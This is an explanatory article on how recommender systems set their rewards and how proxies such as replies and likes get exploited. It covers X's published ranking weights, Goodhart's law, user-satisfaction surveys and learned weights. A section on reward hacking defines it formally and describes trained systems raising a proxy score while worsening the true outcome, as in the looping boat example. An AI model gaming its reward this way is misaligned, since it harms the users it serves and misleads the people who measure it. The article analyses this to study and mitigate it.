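# Reward design and proxy exploitation in recommender systems

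## What a recommender's reward is and how it gets exploited

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders items for a particular user, such as posts in a social feed, films on a streaming service, songs, or products in a shop. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon ran the first large and widely known recommender in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s.

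A recommender ranks items by giving each one a number. The reward is the number that engineers build or train the system to maximize. They compute it from engagement signals, which are recorded user actions such as a click, a like, a reply or a second of viewing. A user wants entertainment or news, and a company wants that user to come back and, usually, to see advertisements. A like stands in for those aims because the company can count likes. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly, and proxy exploitation means raising the proxy without raising what it stands for.

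### One request, from catalogue to screen

When someone opens the For You timeline on X (formerly Twitter), the system first gathers about 1,700 posts to score. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from other accounts whose posts match a model of the user's interests. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced this process through the code the company released in 2025.

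X (2026) describes the steps in more detail in the notes to its May 2026 code release. The system loads the user's recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow. It removes duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts and anything the user has already seen. A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then uses the user's history to estimate the probability of fifteen actions on each remaining post, from a like or a reply to a block or a report. The system combines those probabilities into one score per post. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It then sorts the posts, keeps the top of the list and checks it for deleted posts, spam and gore. It also places advertisements among the results.

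Recommenders find candidates and rank them in separate steps because careful scoring takes a lot of computation. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) describes catalogues of potentially billions of items, from which a fast and deliberately overbroad search keeps a few hundred to a few thousand. Only these reach the ranker, which scores them and puts them in order. Facebook's Video tab has an extra step. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* (2025), a lightweight model selects about 1,000 videos, and the system then computes a relevance score for the top 200. The Disney+ homepage uses the same two-part design, and its ranker, *DRanker* (2026), predicts only whether the viewer will engage with each title and for how long.

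X's transformer scores each post independently of the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent and lets the company store and reuse them. But a post's score then doesn't account for similar posts around it, so X adjusts for variety after scoring.

### The scoring formula

For a user u and an item i, the general form of the score is

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

where a runs over the possible actions, P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a on seeing the item, and wₐ is the action weight, the coefficient that sets how much that action counts. Likes and shares carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Twitter was the first major social media platform to publish its version, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

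Here is the arithmetic for two posts, with invented numbers.

| | Weight | Holiday photo | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 1 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| P(reply) | 10 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| P(report) | −20 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Score | | 0.068 | 0.100 |

The provocative claim goes first. Now cut the weight on replies from 10 to 3 and leave every prediction alone. The photo scores 0.054, the claim scores 0.030, and the order flips. (Real probabilities are mostly smaller than these. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.)

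The people who choose the weights are deciding what the feed is for. Facebook's engineers have set theirs by hand. X's notes give the formula and the signs of the weights but not their values, so an outsider can see how the reward is structured but can't compute it.

Actual scores are often more complicated than a plain weighted sum. For instance, Stray and colleagues mention added terms for source credibility and playlist diversity. Meta uses more than 100 prediction models for Facebook's main feed, including one trained on survey answers to predict whether the user will find a post worth their time. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) also lists the probability that the user will take a screenshot. Meta says it uses so many predictions because "no one prediction is a perfect gauge" of a post's value.

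### Reward as a training signal

The transformer is trained to predict actions accurately, not to maximise the score, so an accurate prediction of a report is as good a result as an accurate prediction of a like. The reward is calculated afterwards from these predictions, and an engineer can change a weight in the formula without retraining anything. In reinforcement learning, "reward" has a second meaning: a signal used in the training itself.

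Reinforcement learning trains a system on the consequences of its own choices. At each step t, the system observes a state, which for a recommender is the user's history and present context. It chooses an item or a list of items, receives a reward rₜ that depends on how the user responds, and then observes the user's new state. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that turns states into choices, to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, a discounted sum in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025) formulates recommendation this way. Suppose one video earns a reward of 1 and the user then leaves, while another earns 0.6 and leads to two more rewards of 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the second video is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 = 1.626, well above the first video's 1, but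 with γ = 0.3 it is worth only 0.834.

People still decide what goes into rₜ, though some companies leave part of that decision to a trained reward model. *RecoMind* (2025) sums user feedback over a single session. At Pinterest, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses a discounted sum of later engagement as a proxy for whether the user returns, which is what the company would like to maximise. A longer horizon therefore changes the proxy but does not remove the gap between it and the goal.

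### Goodhart's law

Platforms use proxies because they have little alternative. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) treats user satisfaction as a hidden quantity that can be inferred only from delayed, noisy and sparse behaviour over days or weeks, but a ranker has to pick the next post now. Narayanan points out that goals such as revenue or happy users don't help with that choice, while engagement provides feedback on every post. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or others, and that correlation is the weak point. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes (2024) uses a theoretical model to argue that optimising for engagement signals can significantly reduce the value users get.

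The general version of the problem is Goodhart's law. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) traces it to the early 1970s, when central banks targeted monetary measures that had kept a stable relationship with inflation. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975, and Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

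How bad this gets depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest case, in which the measure M equals the goal G plus an error ξ. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, an item whose M is two points above average has, on average, a G one point above average. The other point is error, but items with higher scores are still better on average. If instead extreme errors are common enough, because the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G correlate negatively among the top-scoring items, and selecting harder on M makes the outcome worse. This matters for feeds because they show users only the top of a sorted list.

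*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified behind Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting high scorers also selects for the lucky errors in their scores. The standard example is drafting a basketball team on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which it correlated with the goal. A user who writes two replies a day may be enjoying the conversation, but a feed that draws two hundred a day from the same person has probably provoked an argument. Causal Goodhart occurs when raising the measure has no effect on the goal. People reply to friends because they care about them, but ending a post with "agree or disagree?" draws replies that don't come from caring. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party who knows the measure and works to raise it.

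### When a proxy is hackable

If the trained system itself does the exploiting, researchers speak of reward hacking. Their favourite examples come from games, such as the boat that circled to collect power-ups when it should have been racing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J_proxy(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π earns in expectation and J_true(π) for the true reward. The proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

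J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and makes things worse.

For example, a recommender might fill a feed's only slot with either a repair guide or a celebrity quarrel. The guide is worth 3 to the user and gets 2 points of engagement, while the quarrel is worth 1 and gets 5. Switching from always showing the guide to always showing the quarrel raises engagement, the proxy, from 2 to 5 but lowers value to the user, the true reward, from 3 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. If both items got 2 points of engagement, the proxy would not be hackable, because no change of policy could raise it, but it would also be useless for choosing between them.

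A proxy can rank every item correctly and still be hackable. Suppose a documentary, a song and a dull clip are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the user, and the proxy gives them 3, 1 and 0 points. A policy that tosses a coin between the documentary and the dull clip scores higher on the proxy than one that always plays the song (1.5 against 1), but lower on the true reward (1.5 against 2). Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it orders every policy exactly as the true reward does. This holds even when only policies that already score close to the maximum are considered. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always some informative proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable.

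The cleaning robot example shows how much a reward can safely leave out. The owner values three rooms equally. A reward that counts two of them never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. In this setting, omissions are harmless as long as their total value does not exceed that of any single thing the reward counts. A recommender's score based on likes and replies leaves out a great deal, so it may not meet this condition.

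The definition is strict because it counts policy changes that no training run would make. Skalse and colleagues themselves note that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The test starts from a reference policy, which for a platform could be the feed now in service, and requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference. The documentary example does not count as hacking if the reference picks among the three items at random, because the maximising policy always shows the documentary, which is the best item. The looser test is more useful for a platform, which cares more about whether its own optimisation will leave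 users worse off than about whether some bad change is conceivable.

### Who exploits the proxy, and with what results

A ranker can exploit its reward without anyone intending it. Narayanan's example is advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus. Very few people click on any advertisement, so if one viewer in a thousand clicks on one of these out of morbid curiosity, the system counts it as a success. Viewers who were repelled didn't click, and the measure doesn't record their reaction. The system's predictions of clicks may be perfectly accurate here, and a better model would not help.

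Advertisers noticed and learned to supply such pictures. Creators, meaning anyone who makes or posts items, can change the items a ranker has to choose from, so they can deliberately exploit what it first favored by accident. Some cheat outright, and Thomas and Uminsky describe marketplaces for fake followers and fake reviews. Others stay within the rules, for instance by posting large amounts of weaker material so that something catches on.

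Platform teams are the least obvious of the parties that exploit a recommender's reward. A team typically tests a change on a random group of users and ships it if a metric is higher for them than for everyone else. If it tests fifty changes and keeps the five that lengthen sessions most, it favours anything that lengthens sessions, whether or not it is good for users. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, but under enough pressure people do become dishonest. The bank Wells Fargo took the number of products per customer as a sign of lasting relationships, and Thomas and Uminsky recount how its employees ended up opening 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. A platform's incentives also differ from its users'. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention they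 sell to advertisers. For the sales department, longer sessions may be the goal itself, so only users lose when a change lengthens sessions in a way that is bad for them.

Gaming is the easiest bad result to recognise, because the score goes up and nobody gains, as with purchased followers. Harm to users is harder to see because the signals look healthy. Narayanan argues that low-effort signals, such as a swipe or a pause, record impulse more than judgement. A user may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor does not look as they expect, then linger on an angry video and regret it later. The third bad result is narrower content. If a user engages with one author, all of that author's posts tend to score highly, and sorting by score alone fills the feed with posts from a handful of people. On the supply side, viral posts gain reach that posts for small audiences lose.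 Scoring each item separately cannot measure any of this narrowing, because it is a property of the whole list.

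## Deciding what the reward should stand for

The designer of a recommender has to decide what the reward should approximate before setting any weights. The simplest target is engagement itself. The alternatives are stated satisfaction, which is what users say about an item when asked, usually soon after seeing it; considered preference, which is what they would choose for their feed after some thought; and welfare, which is how well their lives go, whatever they think of the feed.

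Suppose someone watches celebrity gossip until one in the morning. Their engagement is high, and they might give the session four stars out of five in a survey afterward. If they were asked on Sunday what the feed should contain, they might leave gossip out, and the lost sleep may have done more harm than either answer suggests. Welfare is harder to use as a reward than engagement, survey ratings or stated preferences, because nobody can measure how a single post affected someone's life.

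### Why platforms trust behaviour, and why critics don't

The main argument for using engagement as the reward is scale. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) puts Twitter's output at about 400 million new posts a day from some 42 million daily users, each of whom reads only a few hundred. Users' actions provide a signal for choosing among those posts and cost almost nothing to collect.

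Behaviour is also harder to fake than an answer. Anyone can tell a survey that they want more opera, but listening to it takes time. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) notes that economists usually favour revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, over stated ones. Stated preferences may not predict what people do, and respondents may adjust their answers to match what they think the questioner wants.

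Critics reply that the same action can have opposite motives. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, a researcher who studies X's feed, objects that platforms oversimplify by equating engagement with values. His colleague Michael Bernstein adds that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a wish for more. Young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (2026) said they had responded to posts out of concern, to disagree, or to support someone, and then received more posts of the same kind. Their accounts are plausible, because a scoring formula with one weight for replies counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. However, interviews can't establish what the ranker did with those responses.

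*The Missing Link* (2026) raises a different objection, which would hold even if every click were sincere. Users cannot reveal a preference for a quality they cannot see. Someone may badly want articles that an editor has checked, but a click on a checked article looks the same as a click on a fabricated one. Users could once partly address this by choosing whom to follow, but now only 7% of what people see on Instagram, and 17% on Facebook, comes from friends or accounts they follow.

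### An impulsive self and a reflective self

It is tempting to blame all this on companies that profit from attention. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, take profit out of the question. The platform in their model wants only to make its users happy, and it still goes wrong, because it infers what people want from what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. (Had it been salad, refilling would have been fine.)

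The model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Only the reflective self's value counts. Each item draws in the impulsive self with probability p, in which case the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self chooses whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

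A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user remains only for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked, on average another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

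If the expected value is negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Here is what happens with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8 as the content gets more moreish.

| p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A team that tracks session length sees it rise from 5 to 9 to 14 items and concludes that each change was an improvement. The user's reflective self then quits, because a session at p = 0.92 would run to 16.5 items and leave the user 1.5 worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

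The team can't detect the problem from session length alone. Suppose it had kept p at 0 and found content that held the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to about 0.89. Sessions would again average nine items, but their value would be 18 instead of 6.

Moreishness isn't always bad, though, because gripping videos are often better. If v rises with p, so that v = 3 + p, the user does best at a p of about 0.55, with a value of 11.5 rather than 10. Engagement can also mislead when no content is moreish. A repair guide might solve the problem in an average of two short videos worth 3 each, while a rambling series takes ten videos worth 1.2 each. With W = 1 and p = 0, the short guide leaves the user with 4 and the series with 2, but the series gets more engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, it is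 either more moreish or, as here, longer in span and lower in value per item. Where no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value.

The disputed step in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. A defender of revealed preference could answer that an evening of gossip is a good way to rest. The model also leaves out habit, because what its users watch never changes them. It shows that longer use can go with lower value, but it contains no measurements, so it cannot show how often this happens.

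### What people on X say about their feeds

Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had selected for each user. As a baseline, they also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed, because a feed full of angry tweets might only mean that the user follows angry people. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

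People said they wanted the tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the political tweets it selected less (0.18). If engagement tracked what people say they want, the algorithm's selection should have scored much higher, because Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. The selected tweets also expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and reading them left people feeling worse about the other side (0.17).

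Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the top ten of roughly twenty. Anger and partisanship fell compared with the algorithm's feed, and happiness rose. But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side barely changed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

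By contrast, earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, unlike other kinds of favouritism. If so, ranking by stated preference won't remove it.

The third feed is the weakest part of the study. It drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, so it can't show what would happen if a platform ranked all its content by stated preference. The audit also measured each feed at only a single moment. The algorithm may have influenced even the chronological baseline, since people tend to follow accounts that a ranked feed has shown them.

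Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values instead of their tweets. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of nineteen basic values, which includes tradition, caring and hedonism. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party, let a browser extension record their For You feed and their feed of followed accounts. A language model trained on human ratings then estimated which values each post expressed.

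The researchers compared each person's ranking of the nineteen values with two other rankings, one by how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the person followed and one by how strongly the algorithm promoted posts that expressed it. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The average correlation was 0.302 for followed accounts, so people follow accounts that broadly fit their values, but it was −0.150 for promotion by the algorithm. For example, the algorithm favoured posts about following rules and the security of society, and demoted posts that expressed caring or dependability. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

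They attribute this to replies. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but for replies the correlation was only 0.056 among Republicans and −0.070 among Democrats. Replies made up just 6.8% of engagement, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. As a result, people who reply to posts they disagree with may be shown more of them.

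This part of the evidence is thin, because the researchers could match only 961 engagement actions, by 149 people, to values. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the mechanism causally, and Epstein called the study observational in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Likes and reposts matched people's values well, so Stanford HAI's summary goes too far in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

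Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported this explanation in response to the study, saying that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that staff knew it. Bier said X had since multiplied the predictor's effect by 15 for posts by friends and cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but if the account is right, the audit describes an earlier version of the feed.

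People may also hold a value without wanting posts about it. A nurse who ranks caring first may open X for football scores. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) narrows this gap by letting people set the weight of each value in their feed, so that the ranking directly targets their considered preferences. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people used these controls to build feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. Epstein, who worked on the 2026 audit, told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers of their own. Neither audit followed people's opinions over time, but Timothy Graham of QUT describes a randomised experiment on 4,965 X users which found that the algorithm moved political views in a conservative direction.

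### From a survey to a reward

Many platforms already use stated preferences in ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions about individual items, and that using these predictions can improve retention. Engagement still dominates ranking, mainly because survey answers are scarce.

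*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, presented in 2025) describes how to use a small number of ratings to estimate satisfaction across a whole platform. The platform asks users to rate, from 1 to 5, an item they recently watched or read. About 2% respond, which leaves roughly one answer for every few thousand engagement signals. The researchers train a model on those answers to predict the probability that a given user would rate a given item 4 or 5. They then apply the model to every interaction, including unrated ones, and use the predicted probability in the reward for a reinforcement learning recommender.

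Users' ratings provide information that completion rates don't. In more than two million rated interactions, higher ratings went with higher completion rates on average, but items that people had played to the same extent received very different ratings.

A designer could add predicted satisfaction to engagement or multiply the two. Christakopoulou and colleagues multiply, so an item needs both to get a high reward. Suppose a user watches one video for ten minutes with a predicted satisfaction of 0.6, and another for six minutes with 0.9. The longer video gets the higher reward from engagement alone (10 against 6) and still does after multiplying (6.0 against 5.4). In live tests, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase the satisfying kind. Setting the reward to zero whenever predicted satisfaction was 0.75 or less did work. In the example, this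 cut-off reduces the longer video's reward to zero and leaves the shorter one's at 5.4.

They tested this against an engagement-only reward for over a month, in one of the components that find candidates for the ranker. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfied engagement fell by 0.93%. These changes are small, but the experiment altered only one source of candidates and left the ranker unchanged. A more serious problem is that success was measured with predictions, because there were too few real answers. The predictions came from a separate model with different inputs, which guards against errors peculiar to the reward's own model. The real answers moved in the same direction, with 5-star ratings up 0.48% and 1- and 2-star ratings down 1.89%. Dislikes, which the satisfaction model had never used, also fell by 1.11%. These results make it unlikely that the gain was an artefact of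 the metric.

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) gives surveys a smaller role at YouTube Shorts, Google's short-video service. It treats a survey answer as one noisy measurement of what the user values, alongside likes, dislikes, skips and watch time. The model first predicts each signal from factors that reveal little about whether the video suits the user, such as the video's length and how often the user likes videos. It then counts only what those factors don't explain as evidence of preference. For example, if one user likes 30% of all videos and another likes 1%, a video that raises those chances to 35% and 5% multiplies the odds of a like by about 1.3 for the first user and about 5 for the second. The video therefore looks like a much better match for the second user.

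The model sorts this remainder into three hidden quantities: how much the user consumes, how readily the user responds, and whether the response is favourable. The ranking score uses consumption and favourability but leaves out readiness to respond, because angry viewers respond too. Leaving it out directly addresses the problem with replies on X.

Over 14 days, YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues don't define that measure, so it is hard to say how much of the rise reflects enjoyment rather than another proxy. In offline tests, their model predicted likes and dislikes better than the existing model but completion slightly worse.

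### Where survey answers mislead

The few people who answer surveys are also not typical, which makes scarcity a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and 600 are satisfied with it. If 3% of the satisfied viewers and 1% of the others answer the survey, the platform receives 18 good ratings and 4 bad ones. That response rate is close to the 2% that Christakopoulou and colleagues report. Satisfaction appears to be 82% when it is really 60%.

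Most of the ratings in Chang and colleagues' data were high, and the researchers suspect that people mainly answer about items they loved. A model trained on such answers can do well by predicting that everyone will be satisfied with everything. To prevent that, the researchers counted each unsatisfied answer several times in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real mix of answers. This teaches the model to tell good items from bad ones, but it doesn't correct for the viewers who never answered. For that, they point to separate work that models who responds.

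Some people also rate more generously than others. In the tests by Christakopoulou and colleagues, a user's history and context alone predicted satisfaction as well as the rated item's own features did. With a fixed cut-off of 0.75, a harsh rater could fall below it on nearly everything, and the recommender would learn little from that person.

People may also answer as the viewer they would like to be. Someone who gives documentaries five stars but never finishes one is expressing an aspiration, and may not watch a feed built on it. Choosing between the aspiration and the habit raises the same dispute as the one over the two selves. Satisfaction surveys also miss qualities that users can't see, such as accuracy, because a viewer who enjoyed a false story will rate it highly.

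A recommender can also exploit predicted answers once they become the reward. Suppose one item would satisfy 70% of viewers but the model predicts 80%, while another would satisfy 80% but the model predicts 72%. If only items with predictions above 75% earn a reward, the worse item earns it and the better one earns nothing. A recommender trained on this reward will favour items that the model overrates, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. Designers can similarly favour a training method because it resembles the method behind their success metric. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that one training method did better in live tests than another, and they suspect this was because it more closely matched the method behind their metric.

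Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys more modestly, to find out how far to trust engagement. If changes that lengthen sessions also lower ratings, the platform should rely less on session length. It can also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the table above, with p at 0.9, users mean to watch five items but watch fourteen. The platform can look at behaviour too. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish. If many users leave when they see a break reminder, that suggests they were no longer enjoying themselves. These checks need far fewer answers than a reward does, but using them as targets would also cause problems, since a platform could, for example, minimise regretted time by driving everyone away.

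## Setting the weights on predicted actions

Someone has to assign a weight to each predicted action, whatever the platform wants its reward to represent. X is the best-documented case. In the code Twitter released in March 2023, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

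X released the code for its newer, transformer-based system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), but did not add working weights until 13 August. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the weights, and Social Media Today gave the same figures for the main actions. By early December X had raised the weight on likes.

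| Predicted action | 13 August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 | 20 |
| Replying to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Replying to any other post | 5 | 5 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking the post | 0.5 | 0.708 |

The August configuration also gave a weight of 5 to a quote, 2 to an ordinary share, 1 to a repost, 0.4 to opening the post, 0.2 to following an external link and 0.05 to opening a photo or video. The weight on opening a post seems to have since fallen to 0.274. Each predicted second of viewing added only 0.004, so 125 seconds added as much as a like that was certain to happen. That may change, because Elon Musk, X's owner, said in October that the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes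 UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that the higher weight for mutual follows, meaning two people who follow each other, dates from July. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, explains that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for these pairs. This quadruples the weight, whereas Nikita Bier described a fifteenfold increase.

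### Two posts under X's weights

Here are two posts scored on likes and replies alone, with the December weights.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 × 0.708 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.164 |
| Post B | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.15 × 0.708 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.131 |

Post A ranks first, although the user is more than seven times as likely to like post B. To put B first, X would have to raise the weight on likes to about 0.96 or cut the weight on replies to about 3.7. Under the 2023 weights, the gap would have been much wider, with A scoring 0.415 and B 0.143.

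X's later adjustments can also reverse the order. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author, which would lower A to 0.123, below B. B would also win if its author were a mutual follow, because X would then use a reply weight of 20, raising B to 0.206. If A's author were the mutual follow instead, A would score 0.614. The bonus therefore adds much more to a friend's post that people are likely to answer than to one they enjoy without replying.

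### Probabilities, not counts

Each of X's August weights multiplies the predicted probability that the viewer will take an action. The formula does not count what other people have already done. Past actions do affect the predictions, but mainly, according to X, for people who behave in similar ways. Social Media Today described the weights as points per action, and other readers divided X's weight on a report, −234, by its weight on a like and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct this.

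Rare actions need larger weights to affect the ranking. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link. With the August weights, the like contributes 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the score and the copied link contributes 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01. The contributions are equal because copying the link is 40 times rarer than liking the post but has 40 times the weight.

The ratio of two weights therefore combines how much X values each action with how often people take it. An outsider who doesn't know the frequencies can't tell from the weights how many likes X considers a reply to be worth. Comparisons over time have the same problem. The weight on a reply has fallen from 27 times that on a like to about 7 times, but if the new model predicts more replies than the old one did, they may influence the feed about as much as before.

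### Where the numbers come from

In most companies, people choose the weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) describes employees who rely on live experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. TikTok has stated that it weights actions by their value to the user, and leaked documents show a formula that adds weighted predictions for likes, comments, plays and playing time. Companies still set weights by hand partly because staff can understand them. For example, a manager who wants fewer arguments in the feed can lower one weight and observe the effect.

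Another method is to fit the weights to a later outcome. The platform records what users did and whether they came back, then looks for the weighted sum of actions that best predicts their return. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes a version from the Indian social media company ShareChat. The ranker predicts nine kinds of behaviour, including likes, shares and ending the session, and engineers searched for the weights that made the combined score correlate most strongly with retention. For a plain weighted sum, this search gives the same weights as a linear regression, apart from their overall scale.

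The weakness of this method is that a correlation across users may have nothing to do with the feed. Suppose enthusiasts reply to four posts a day and 90% of them return the next day, while casual users never reply and 40% return. A regression that predicts return visits from replies alone would give replies a large weight. But a feed that provokes casual users into replying won't turn them into enthusiasts, and might drive some of them away. This is causal Goodhart, and the error is in the weights before the ranker starts optimising for them.

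Live experiments avoid that confusion because they assign weights to users at random. ShareChat's engineers adjusted their fitted weights by hand over several rounds of such tests. Jeunen and colleagues call the approach effective but costly. Nine weights with five possible values each make almost two million combinations, and testing even one requires a large number of users because most changes to a ranker have tiny effects.

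### Learning the weights from randomised users

Jeunen and colleagues treat choosing the weights as a decision a policy can learn to make. The policy's action is the whole set of weights, and its reward is whatever long-term result the company wants.

To collect data, they gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights for three weeks and logged what each user did. They could then estimate how a new policy would perform without deploying it, using

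estimated reward = Σ ρ(a)·r / Σ ρ(a), with ρ(a) = π_new(a) / π_old(a)

where a is the set of weights a user received, r is the reward from that user, and π_old(a) and π_new(a) are the probabilities of choosing those weights under the randomised policy and the new one. Suppose half the users had a reply weight of 2 and half had 6, and 40% and 44% of them came back. A policy that gives 90% of users a weight of 6 would count each user in the first half 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times and each user in the second half 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times. The estimate is 43.6%. (Real weights vary continuously, so almost nobody receives exactly the set under consideration, and the method counts people whose weights were close to it.)

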